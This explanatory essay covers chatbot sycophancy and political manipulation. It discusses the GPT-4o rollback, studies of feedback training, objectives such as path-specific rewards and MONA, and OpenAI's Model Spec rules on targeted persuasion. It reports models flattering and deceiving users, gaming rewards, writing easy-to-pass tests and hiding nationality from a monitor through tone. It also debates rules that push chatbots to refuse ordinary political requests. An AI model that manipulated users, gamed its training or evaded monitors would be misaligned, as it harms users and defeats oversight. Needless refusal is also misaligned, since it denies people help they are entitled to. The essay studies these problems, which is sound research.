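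*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also separates sycophancy from manipulation and suggests how sycophancy could lead to manipulation. Agreeable replies could keep a person talking and sharing sensitive details, which the system could then use to narrow the person's choices. Existing studies have not established the whole sequence, so the paper offers it as a mechanism to test.

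Flattery can also be manipulative by itself, as when a chatbot praises a voter's judgement until she drops her doubts about her candidate. A chatbot that does this to supporters of every party favours none of them, so a test for partisan bias alone could miss it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly because of this kind of training. It had released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Urging someone to act on impulse comes close to manipulation, though OpenAI did not report how often this happened or whether anyone acted on it.

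By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory of past conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the ratings probably amplified the shift. Because the changes arrived together, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

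The company's checks before release failed for different reasons:

- **Automated tests** looked good, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** felt that the behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' unease and went ahead.

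The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been used to train the model. A model that has learned to please raters will do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

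OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce answers that people enjoy at first and regret later. It could also strengthen the incentive that Kasirzadeh and Evans found in their recommender, because a system rewarded over a longer period has more time to change what satisfies its users.

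### Do simulated users exaggerate the problem?

An obvious objection to the experiment by Williams and colleagues is that the simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had instructed them to. The researchers themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. Real users might notice the deception, give a thumbs-down or not rate the answer at all.

The best reply is the 2% result, which requires only that a few people give ratings that work against their own interests. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. Those people were harder to fool than ordinary users in one respect, because the model knew nothing about the individual evaluator and could not tailor its answers.

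Later work with real users supports part of the reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract heart emojis, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. They combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared the versions on at least a million live prompts each. A small weight on predicted hearts increased actual hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

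The more strongly trained version became more cheerful and scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It also began saying goodbye unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and tended to give low scores to justified refusals. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

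Needless goodbyes game the score but hardly manipulate anyone. Han and colleagues show that training on users' real reactions can distort a chatbot's behaviour even when the training also rewards helpfulness and safety. They found nothing like the lies in the booking experiment, but their measures of hearts, tone, helpfulness and safety could easily miss manipulation of a small group.

There is also direct evidence that real people reward answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate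 or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and conversations with potential for harm may not have caused any.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Users also trusted the sycophantic models more, which could lead them to return and give higher ratings.

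The objection is therefore valid for the most dramatic results, because none of these studies shows a chatbot that learned from real users to pick out a vulnerable minority and deceive them. But it doesn't refute the mechanism, since real users do reward some answers that are bad for them, and training on their reactions can make a chatbot worse.

### Sycophancy that starts before feedback training

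Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training across 30 lines of development. They gave each version a short moral story with an answer already filled in, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and they measured how much more often the model abandoned the answer after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

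Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of giving in rose from 24 to 59 percentage points when its developers added instruction-style data before post-training. Post-training then raised the extra chance in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

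Post-training more clearly affected which questions a model gave in on. After it, models built from the same base gave in on different questions, so a developer who finds that one chatbot stands firm on a question cannot assume that a related chatbot will too. Huang and Cai tested moral judgements and factual claims, so whether the same holds for political opinions remains open.

These results weaken the common claim that feedback training creates sycophancy. A developer who removes user ratings from training may still have a sycophantic chatbot. The results do not contradict Williams and colleagues, who also started with a model that often agreed with users and then made it much more sycophantic by rewarding agreement.

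### What is known about current products

OpenAI has confirmed that it used ratings from ordinary users as a reward signal in 2025, and Meta tested heart reactions in its live product. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays "a central role" in post-training across the field, although developers also use artificial examples based on written rules. They found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

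"Human feedback" can mean ratings from paid evaluators or from users. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal their opinions and worries in conversation, and a memory feature can carry these over to the next one, so a model trained on user ratings can learn to tailor its tricks to each user. Companies have reasons to use these ratings, because they are free and pleasing users is good for business.

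The published accounts do not show how much weight today's chatbots give to user ratings, or whether any company rewards its model when users return. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as signals, but warn that retention is hard to predict from a single reply. In theory, manipulation should earn more reward under such long-term signals. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps rather than one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

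## Training objectives that give no credit for changing a user's mind

When Williams and colleagues filtered bad conversations out of the training data, much of the manipulation remained. A more direct remedy is to change the training objective so that a chatbot gets no extra credit when a user changes her mind. Researchers have described several such objectives and tested some in simulations, mostly of recommender systems.

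### The incentive as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward, and others for whatever else matters, such as the user's opinion. An arrow between two nodes means that one directly affects the other. For a chatbot trained on users' ratings, a very simple diagram has three arrows:

- **answer → opinion**, because what the chatbot writes can change what the user thinks of the candidates;
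- **opinion → approval**, because what she thinks of the candidates affects how she rates the answer;
- **answer → approval**, because she also rates the answer for its clarity and usefulness.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which a system has over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to more reward. The incentive exists if, under every strategy that earns the most reward, giving the variable the value it would have had under some other decision, with everything else unchanged, would change the expected reward.

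They also proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The user's opinion meets this condition through the chain answer → opinion → approval, but their original opinion, from before the conversation, does not, because the chatbot can't change it. A chain shows only that an incentive is possible, since its strength depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. Without such a chain, the incentive cannot exist, whatever the numbers are.

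Everitt and colleagues apply this to a recommender that earns reward for clicks and could earn more by stirring up emotions that make a user's clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender would still gain by offering posts she would like, but not by changing what she likes. They warn that the model must predict what she would click on if earlier posts had not influenced her.

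That warning also applies to chatbots. RLHF may resemble the same safeguard because a separate model predicts people's approval, but the chatbot can still gain by influencing them. People rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds, so the separate model learns what influenced readers approve of.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from control incentives. Intention concerns the reasons a system chose its strategy, while a control incentive concerns whether the best strategies would gain or lose from control over a variable. A developer can therefore look for incentives in the training design before there is a model to examine.

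### Leaving one path out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate" for variables that are easy to harm deliberately and hard to write a good reward for, such as political beliefs. Few people would trust a chatbot developer to specify which political opinions users should hold. A path-specific objective avoids the need to do so by excluding any gain the system obtains by changing the delicate variable.

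In slightly simplified notation, ordinary training increases the average value of

**U(a, Z(a), π, ε)**

and path-specific training increases the average value of

**U(a, Z(ā), π, ε)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- **a** is the action under consideration, here an answer.
- **ā** is a default action, for example a plain neutral answer.
- **Z** is the delicate variable, here the user's opinion. Z(a) is the opinion she would have after answer a, and Z(ā) is the opinion she would have after the default.
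- **π** is the policy, meaning the strategy that the system will follow in later steps.
- **ε** stands for all the chance factors that the diagram leaves out.
- **U** is the total reward that results.

The full definition also specifies G′, the part of the diagram whose arrows still count. It subtracts the reward the default action would receive, which is the same for every candidate answer and so does not affect which one scores highest.

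Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth a reward of 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way could adapt to a user who had changed her mind after a televised debate, but it would gain nothing by changing her mind itself.

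### A worked example

Suppose an undecided voter asks about candidates A and B, and the chatbot has two possible answers. It can inform her by setting out both records, including A's vote against new housing. She then stays undecided and approves of the answer at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Or it can steer her by praising A and omitting that vote. Steering wins her over half the time, and she then approves at 0.95. Otherwise she senses a sales pitch and approves at 0.60. (All the numbers are invented.)

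| Answer | Approval if she changes her mind | Approval if she does not | Ordinary score | Score with her opinion held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Steer | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.60 |

The ordinary score for steering is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, so training favours steering. The path-specific objective scores both answers as though she were still undecided, which does not require the developer to decide whether A deserved her vote. Steering then scores 0.60, which is lower than the score for informing. The difference between 0.775 and 0.60 is what the chatbot gained by changing her mind, and the test for an instrumental control incentive checks for this difference.

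### Estimating an opinion that nobody observed

The 0.60 is difficult to estimate because it represents how users would rate the steering answer if it had not changed their minds, and it did change the minds of half of them. The obvious estimate comes from the other half's ratings, but this works only if nothing hidden affects both how easily people change their minds and how they rate answers. Trusting people may well change their minds more easily and rate answers higher, in which case 0.60 is too low for them.

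These effects are harder to measure in longer conversations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot determine them without further assumptions. A simulation can supply those assumptions, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

They suggest three ways to estimate the uninfluenced opinion. The most principled is to simulate how the opinion would develop under a trustworthy default policy. If that is impossible, the developer can use a rule for how such opinions usually change, or assume the opinion stays at its starting value.

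They tried all three in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Each version slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The default-policy version did slightly better than the others. None stopped the drift, because the simulated users are built to become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

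The experiment supports the method for a system that picks articles by number and whose designers know exactly how its users work. A chatbot developer lacks that knowledge and would also need to measure users' political opinions from their conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep the reward for engagement but add two terms that can offset it. Their objective values each item the user picks by her current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender. A system that turns a moderate user into a partisan and then supplies partisan articles scores well by her current preferences but badly by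 the other two.

The developer has to predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this on records of what simulated users saw and chose. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, they also had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices.

In the simulation, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 for a recommender trained for the long term. The researchers call this a slight loss, though it is about 30%. The sum of the three values rose from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, because the penalised system was trained to increase that sum. More encouragingly, the benefit remained when they trained the recommender on their learned model of users. The sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17 instead of 3.36, so a developer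 who relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

A penalty also weakens the incentive to steer users without removing it. In the worked example, averaging the three values gives steering (0.775 + 0.60 + 0.60) ÷ 3, or about 0.66, which is less than the 0.70 for informing. But if steering changed 90% of minds instead of half, its average would be 0.705 and it would win again. The penalty therefore fails when manipulation is most effective, unless the developer gives it more weight. A heavier penalty reduces engagement further and discourages more harmless changes, because it applies to every shift outside a short list of safe ones.

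### Short-horizon training with an overseer

Some manipulation takes several steps. For example, a chatbot might alarm a voter in one reply so that she values its reassurance later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to remove the reward for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps, so an early step can earn credit for what it makes possible. In MONA, a step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be later without seeing its results. Alarming a voter would earn credit only if the overseer approved of it at the time.

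The researchers tested this on two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewritten version, which the monitor didn't detect. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's. With MONA, changing the nationality no longer affected the decisions.

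In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. The MONA version earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate tests. None of these experiments involved persuading a person, although the slanted loan summaries resemble a slanted account of a candidate.

The overseer's estimate must not depend on real results. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, nationality reappeared in the summaries. MONA also reduces performance, because the system cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value.

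MONA's main limitation for chatbots is that it doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as an example and acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. In the worked example, steering takes a single answer, so if the voter's own rating is the approval, steering still scores higher, 0.775 to 0.70. An overseer who knew about A's housing vote could mark the answer down, but one who didn't would probably miss the omission.

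### Removing or filtering user ratings

A developer who filters ratings has to estimate which highly rated answers are harmful. The diagram helps explain why filtering only partly worked for Williams and colleagues. Filtering removes some answers from training, but the arrow from the user's opinion to her approval remains, so the model still gains from any influence the filter misses.

Removing user ratings altogether deletes that arrow. The developer must then use other evidence, such as paid raters' judgements, to estimate what users want, and loses free information about which answers helped real people. Paid raters have opinions too, so a similar arrow runs through them, although the chatbot can't tailor its manipulation to each rater as it can to each user. Williams and colleagues did not test training without user ratings, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

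This is probably the easiest option for most developers, because it requires no model of how opinions change. It can also be combined with the others. A developer could drop user ratings for political conversations and keep them for conversations about recipes.

### Honest information changes opinions too

A good answer about a ballot measure often changes what the reader thinks. Suppose a renter wrongly believes that Measure 4 would abolish her rent cap. A correct answer convinces 80% of people like her. Approval is 0.90 among those it convinces and 0.40 among the rest, so its ordinary score is 0.80. A vague answer that doesn't correct the mistake scores 0.60. If the developer uses a path-specific objective that protects her belief about the measure, the correct answer gets no credit for correcting her mistake and scores only 0.40, less than the vague one.

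An objective that gives no credit for changing a user's mind may even encourage flattery. An answer that agrees with what the user already thinks can earn her approval without changing her mind, so holding her opinion fixed doesn't lower its score.

Protecting only the voter's preference between candidates, while letting her factual beliefs count, would bring back part of the original problem, because the steering answer in the worked example influenced her by giving her a false picture of A's record. A better response is to reward accuracy separately, using a check that doesn't depend on the user's reaction. If an accurate and complete answer earned a bonus of 0.30, the correct answer about Measure 4 would get the highest score, 0.70. The developer would then need a reliable way to judge accuracy and completeness, which is easier for a rent cap than for a candidate's whole record.

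A path-specific objective gives the chatbot no credit for changing people's opinions, but it does not require the chatbot to leave them unchanged. The chatbot can still inform people if another part of the objective rewards it for doing so.

### The baseline is a choice

Each of these calculations compares the user with how she would be if the chatbot had not influenced her. Assuming her opinion would have stayed as it was at the start is simple, but over a long campaign the chatbot would serve views she no longer holds. Predicting how her opinion would have changed without the chatbot requires the same political judgement as defining harm. Using a random recommender as the baseline is not neutral either, because what it shows depends on which articles exist.

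Someone has to write the neutral default answer, which seems the natural baseline for a chatbot, and their choice of which facts come first can determine whether steering or informing scores higher. Suppose the default answer would lead a share p of voters to prefer A, and those voters would approve of the steering answer at 0.95. Steering then scores 0.60 + 0.35p, so it beats informing again once p exceeds about 29%, assuming that informing still scores 0.70. The chatbot gets no credit for changing minds, since the baseline fixes p. Steering scores higher because many people would have liked to hear praise of A anyway, but it still wins over voters who would otherwise have stayed undecided.

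A developer could test several reasonable defaults and distrust any result that depends on which one is used. This would show where the choice of default matters, though it would not make the baseline neutral.

### Can any objective avoid the problem?

A later paper by some of the same researchers who proposed the preference penalty gives a pessimistic answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight objectives for a system whose user can change. The objectives differ in which version of the user judges the results, and each has a weakness:

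| Objective | Who judges the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can lock in old views |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
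| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence on her allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user at each moment, one step at a time | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

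Carroll and colleagues classify both the path-specific objective and the preference penalty under natural shifts. They argue that such objectives can still lead to unwanted influence. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life he has chosen. The assistant changed his preferences even though it judged its actions by his old ones.

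This is consistent with the proof by Everitt and colleagues, because the two papers define incentives differently. Everitt and colleagues say an incentive exists only if changing the person is a means to reward. Carroll and colleagues count any case in which every optimal strategy makes the person develop differently than she would have if the system had done nothing. Derek's change of heart is a side effect, so only Carroll and colleagues' broader definition includes it.

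ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a strategy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction, and if no other permitted strategy is better for one version without being worse for another. Telling a voter where her polling station is would probably pass, but comparing two candidates might not, because a version of her who ended up supporting the candidate who compared badly could object. Applied strictly, the rule would push a chatbot towards refusing to answer many ordinary political questions.

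The paper's examples are small and invented. They prove that each objective can fail in some cases, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users. They also don't show that the objectives are equally bad. A chatbot that sometimes changes people as a side effect seems preferable to one that is rewarded more the better it manipulates them. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

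### Influence without an incentive

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unplanned effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate variable "stable" when side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences.

That is less reassuring for a chatbot with millions of users, because any slant it has picked up from its training text pulls all of them in the same direction. A path-specific objective would not remove such a slant, because the slant never depended on a reward for changing minds. Nor would it remove manipulative phrases that a model learned by imitating human writing. Farquhar and colleagues add that one bad example can show that a variable is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove. A developer who adopts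 one of these objectives therefore still has to test how the finished chatbot affects people.

### Use by AI developers

In January 2025, the Google DeepMind researchers who developed MONA advised developers not to train the systems of that time with it. This is the clearest statement from a laboratory about using any of these methods. The researchers thought that the possible harm was limited and that developers could still detect and correct bad behaviour, so they recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them. Covert manipulation of voters over a long conversation might be such a case.

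The papers on path-specific objectives and preference penalties report simulations and theory, but no trials in deployed chatbots. Developers publish little about how they combine their reward signals, so some may use related methods without saying so.

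## What developers' written rules permit and forbid

Some AI developers publish detailed accounts of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its account the Model Spec, and Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude. Both companies also have usage policies, which bind customers rather than models. A usage policy can forbid a political campaign from doing something that the chatbot would help with.

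In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned instead to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and to look for violations after release.

### The Model Spec and its versions

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec three times since October 2025. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a December 2025 version that added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 version that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in questions and the model's own limits. The third update, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

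In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared this last version with its predecessor and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. In a summary reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI says it adjusted some defaults but mentions no change to the rule on political targeting. Individual clauses of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) may still have changed.

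In that version, OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

- **Root** rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- **System** rules are OpenAI's too, but it can vary them between products or groups of users.
- **Developer** instructions come from the company that builds a product on the model, usually in what most people call a system prompt.
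- **User** instructions come from the person in the conversation. OpenAI also places some of its own defaults at this level, and users or developers can change those by asking explicitly.
- **Guidelines** are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate need not add that it may swear.

OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 text of its Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec is therefore evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but only tests can establish whether they behave that way.

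### No agenda of the model's own

Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids the model to steer users, directly or indirectly, to pursue its own agenda. Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, stressing or omitting certain viewpoints, or refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI reasons that forming opinions is core to a person's autonomy and identity.

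OpenAI's list includes omissions such as leaving out candidate A's vote against new housing. But if the chatbot merely learned to do this from user ratings, a strict reader could say that it has no agenda and so has not broken the rule. A separate clause against lying also covers omissions that would materially change what the user believes, but only deliberate ones, and a model's intent is difficult to establish. The list of forms is probably the most useful part for a tester, who can look for a missing fact without determining the model's intent.

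OpenAI is unusual in including refusals. A related guideline tells the model never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, since OpenAI reasons that refusing endorses the status quo. The European Commission's draft accepts a refusal to give voting advice as a safeguard. The two are compatible because a chatbot can decline to choose a party and still discuss all of them. A chatbot that avoided politics altogether would satisfy the Commission but violate OpenAI's guideline, unless a developer had overridden that guideline.

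### Objectivity as a default

OpenAI wants its model to take an objective point of view unless someone asks for something else. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On contested moral questions, it should explain the main views and the strongest arguments for each without taking a side, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If a user asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax, a good answer covers both the public services the revenue could fund and the risk that investment would fall.

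OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong. It concedes that neutrality on other questions may be controversial because some people consider one side immoral, but it argues that an assistant exists to help humanity, not to shape it.

Because objectivity is a user-level default, people can ask for one-sided arguments. If asked, the model should write a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys, and if a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", it should argue for taxes. But the request has to be explicit. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version forbids the model from inferring that someone wants a particular viewpoint only from what it thinks they want to hear. That rule prohibits the pandering that Williams and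 colleagues produced in their political experiment.

### When a developer takes a side without telling the user

Developers can also change the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the correct answer begins with "No" and argues against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It says it generally gives developers broad latitude, but that some intentional deception violates its usage policies and can lead to action against the developer's account.

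OpenAI says that in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, customisation by others must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. It encourages other companies to follow the same principles in their products but does not require them to.

The affirmative-action chatbot states its opinion, so a user can discount it. The "neutral voting assistant" that a consultant secretly sets up to favour candidate A is worse because it hides its bias. OpenAI's default rule forbids the model from quietly applying instructions in a way that misleads the user, but makes an exception for instructions the developer has marked as confidential. An explicit developer instruction can also override the clause against lying. The rule on political targeting may not apply if the assistant gives every voter the same slanted answer.

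That leaves OpenAI's usage policies and its general commitment not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. So on a literal reading, the model might well comply, and OpenAI would have to catch the consultant by other means.

There are good reasons for this latitude. A debate-training app needs a stubborn opponent, and a party may want a chatbot that argues for its programme. The model also can't see the web page around the conversation, which may clearly label the chatbot as part of A's campaign. OpenAI points out that the model does not know whether a separate user exists or what that person sees. An investigator who looks at the whole product can judge whether it deceives anyone more reliably than the model can.

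This defence justifies letting developers choose a chatbot's viewpoint, but not letting them hide it. Under OpenAI's current rules, the model should neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist, so a suspicious voter can't reliably find out about them by asking the chatbot. OpenAI could still let developers choose a viewpoint but add a root rule requiring the chatbot to admit that it has instructions to take a political side if a user sincerely asks. This wouldn't hinder a debate app or an openly partisan chatbot.

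### The ban on targeted political persuasion

OpenAI's strictest political rule forbids content, advice and instructions "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The rule is at root level, so neither a developer nor a user can switch it off. OpenAI allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician or party benefits, unless the content exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulative purposes.

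OpenAI illustrates the rule with four requests:

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice | Write it |
| A 41-year-old father who leans towards X asks the model to change his view | Give information on his interests and general arguments for Candidate Y, but no tailored persuasion |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, and offer a persuasive letter that is not personally targeted |
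| Posts that stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18–25 through their economic anxieties | Refuse, and offer posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |

The speech for Candidate X can be as one-sided as any campaign speech because it is not aimed at a particular person. The letter to the neighbour, whom OpenAI calls John, would count as manipulation under almost any definition because it is meant to exploit a known weakness.

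The posts for young Britons are a harder case, because many young people worry about money for good reasons and a post could describe those reasons accurately. The sample refusal is based on the attempt to influence the political views of a specific demographic group and does not mention the anxieties. OpenAI also forbids a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, although that request involves no deception, pressure or exploitation of a weakness. The rule's heading refers to "targeted manipulation", but the examples show that OpenAI treats targeting alone as enough to forbid a request.

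OpenAI also forbids helping a user who asks how to turn Indian voters against their current government. India has more than 900 million voters, so it is unclear why they don't count as a broad audience, and OpenAI doesn't explain. It may have been thinking of foreign interference, or it may consider a request for a strategy more dangerous than a request for a speech.

The rule may also have a gap. OpenAI lists it under "restricted content", which the model may translate, summarise or correct if the user supplies it and the model adds nothing new. A user who had already written the letter to John could apparently have its grammar corrected. OpenAI argues that such help adds little harm because the user already has the text. That is convincing for correcting spelling but less so for translation, which could bring a manipulative message to voters who couldn't otherwise read it.

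### Why a user cannot ask for tailored arguments

In the second example, a father who wants to test his own beliefs mentions his two young daughters and his interest in AI policy, says he is thinking of voting for X, and asks the model to change his view. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a mistake. It also counts a direct argument that X would be terrible for AI policy as a mistake, because anyone could then get around the ban by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

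A campaign worker trying to win over fathers who care about AI could tell a chatbot he is one, ask it to change his mind, and send its answer to thousands of them. The chatbot receives the same words from him as from an honest user, so it has to treat both alike. Unlike the honest user, the fathers who receive the campaign's message have not consented to being persuaded.

The argument is sound, but the permitted answer gives much of the same help. The campaign worker still learns which issues might interest a father of daughters and gets general arguments for Y, and he could combine the two in a few minutes. The rule slows targeting, especially for someone who wants thousands of different versions, but does not prevent it.

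The rule also makes answers less useful to honest users. Someone who wants to test his opinion learns most from the objections that apply to his own situation, and a well-informed friend would offer them. Even the permitted answer is partly tailored, because the model chooses facts to suit a parent with an interest in AI. A biased choice of facts could steer him as effectively as an argument.

The example about taxes makes the distinction look even smaller. In it, the model should try to change the user's mind, apparently because taxes are a general topic and the user has revealed nothing about himself. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might already know his age, job and family. OpenAI's examples don't make clear whether it must then ignore that information.

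### Ordinary campaigns also address groups

Political campaigns have long raised different issues with different groups. A candidate might write to pensioners about bus passes and to students about rent, and a union might tell nurses which party has promised them higher pay. Such messages can be honest and useful, because they tell people about policies that affect them. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should refuse to write them if the aim is to change a particular group's political views. The rule apparently also covers individuals, so the model should refuse to help someone write a sincere letter to persuade an undecided cousin.

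A rule meant to protect voters could give established parties a small advantage. A well-funded party has staff to write for each group of voters, while a first-time school board candidate may depend on a chatbot.

OpenAI defends the rule as a precaution, since it expects its models to become more persuasive. It says they still help with most political content, and it is looking for ways to allow more. It had a chance to relax the rule in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and political content was one of the areas where they differed.

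Many survey participants wanted more tailored political content. OpenAI declined because of the risks of large-scale individualised targeting, according to a summary of its decisions by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. OpenAI argues that participants judged single prompts without necessarily considering wider effects, such as large-scale targeted persuasion. This is a fair point, since wanting one tailored answer does not imply approving of a million tailored messages. But nobody asked participants whether they would support the ban after considering these effects, so the survey does not show that they would. It also covered only people who could read English and prompts that OpenAI had chosen.

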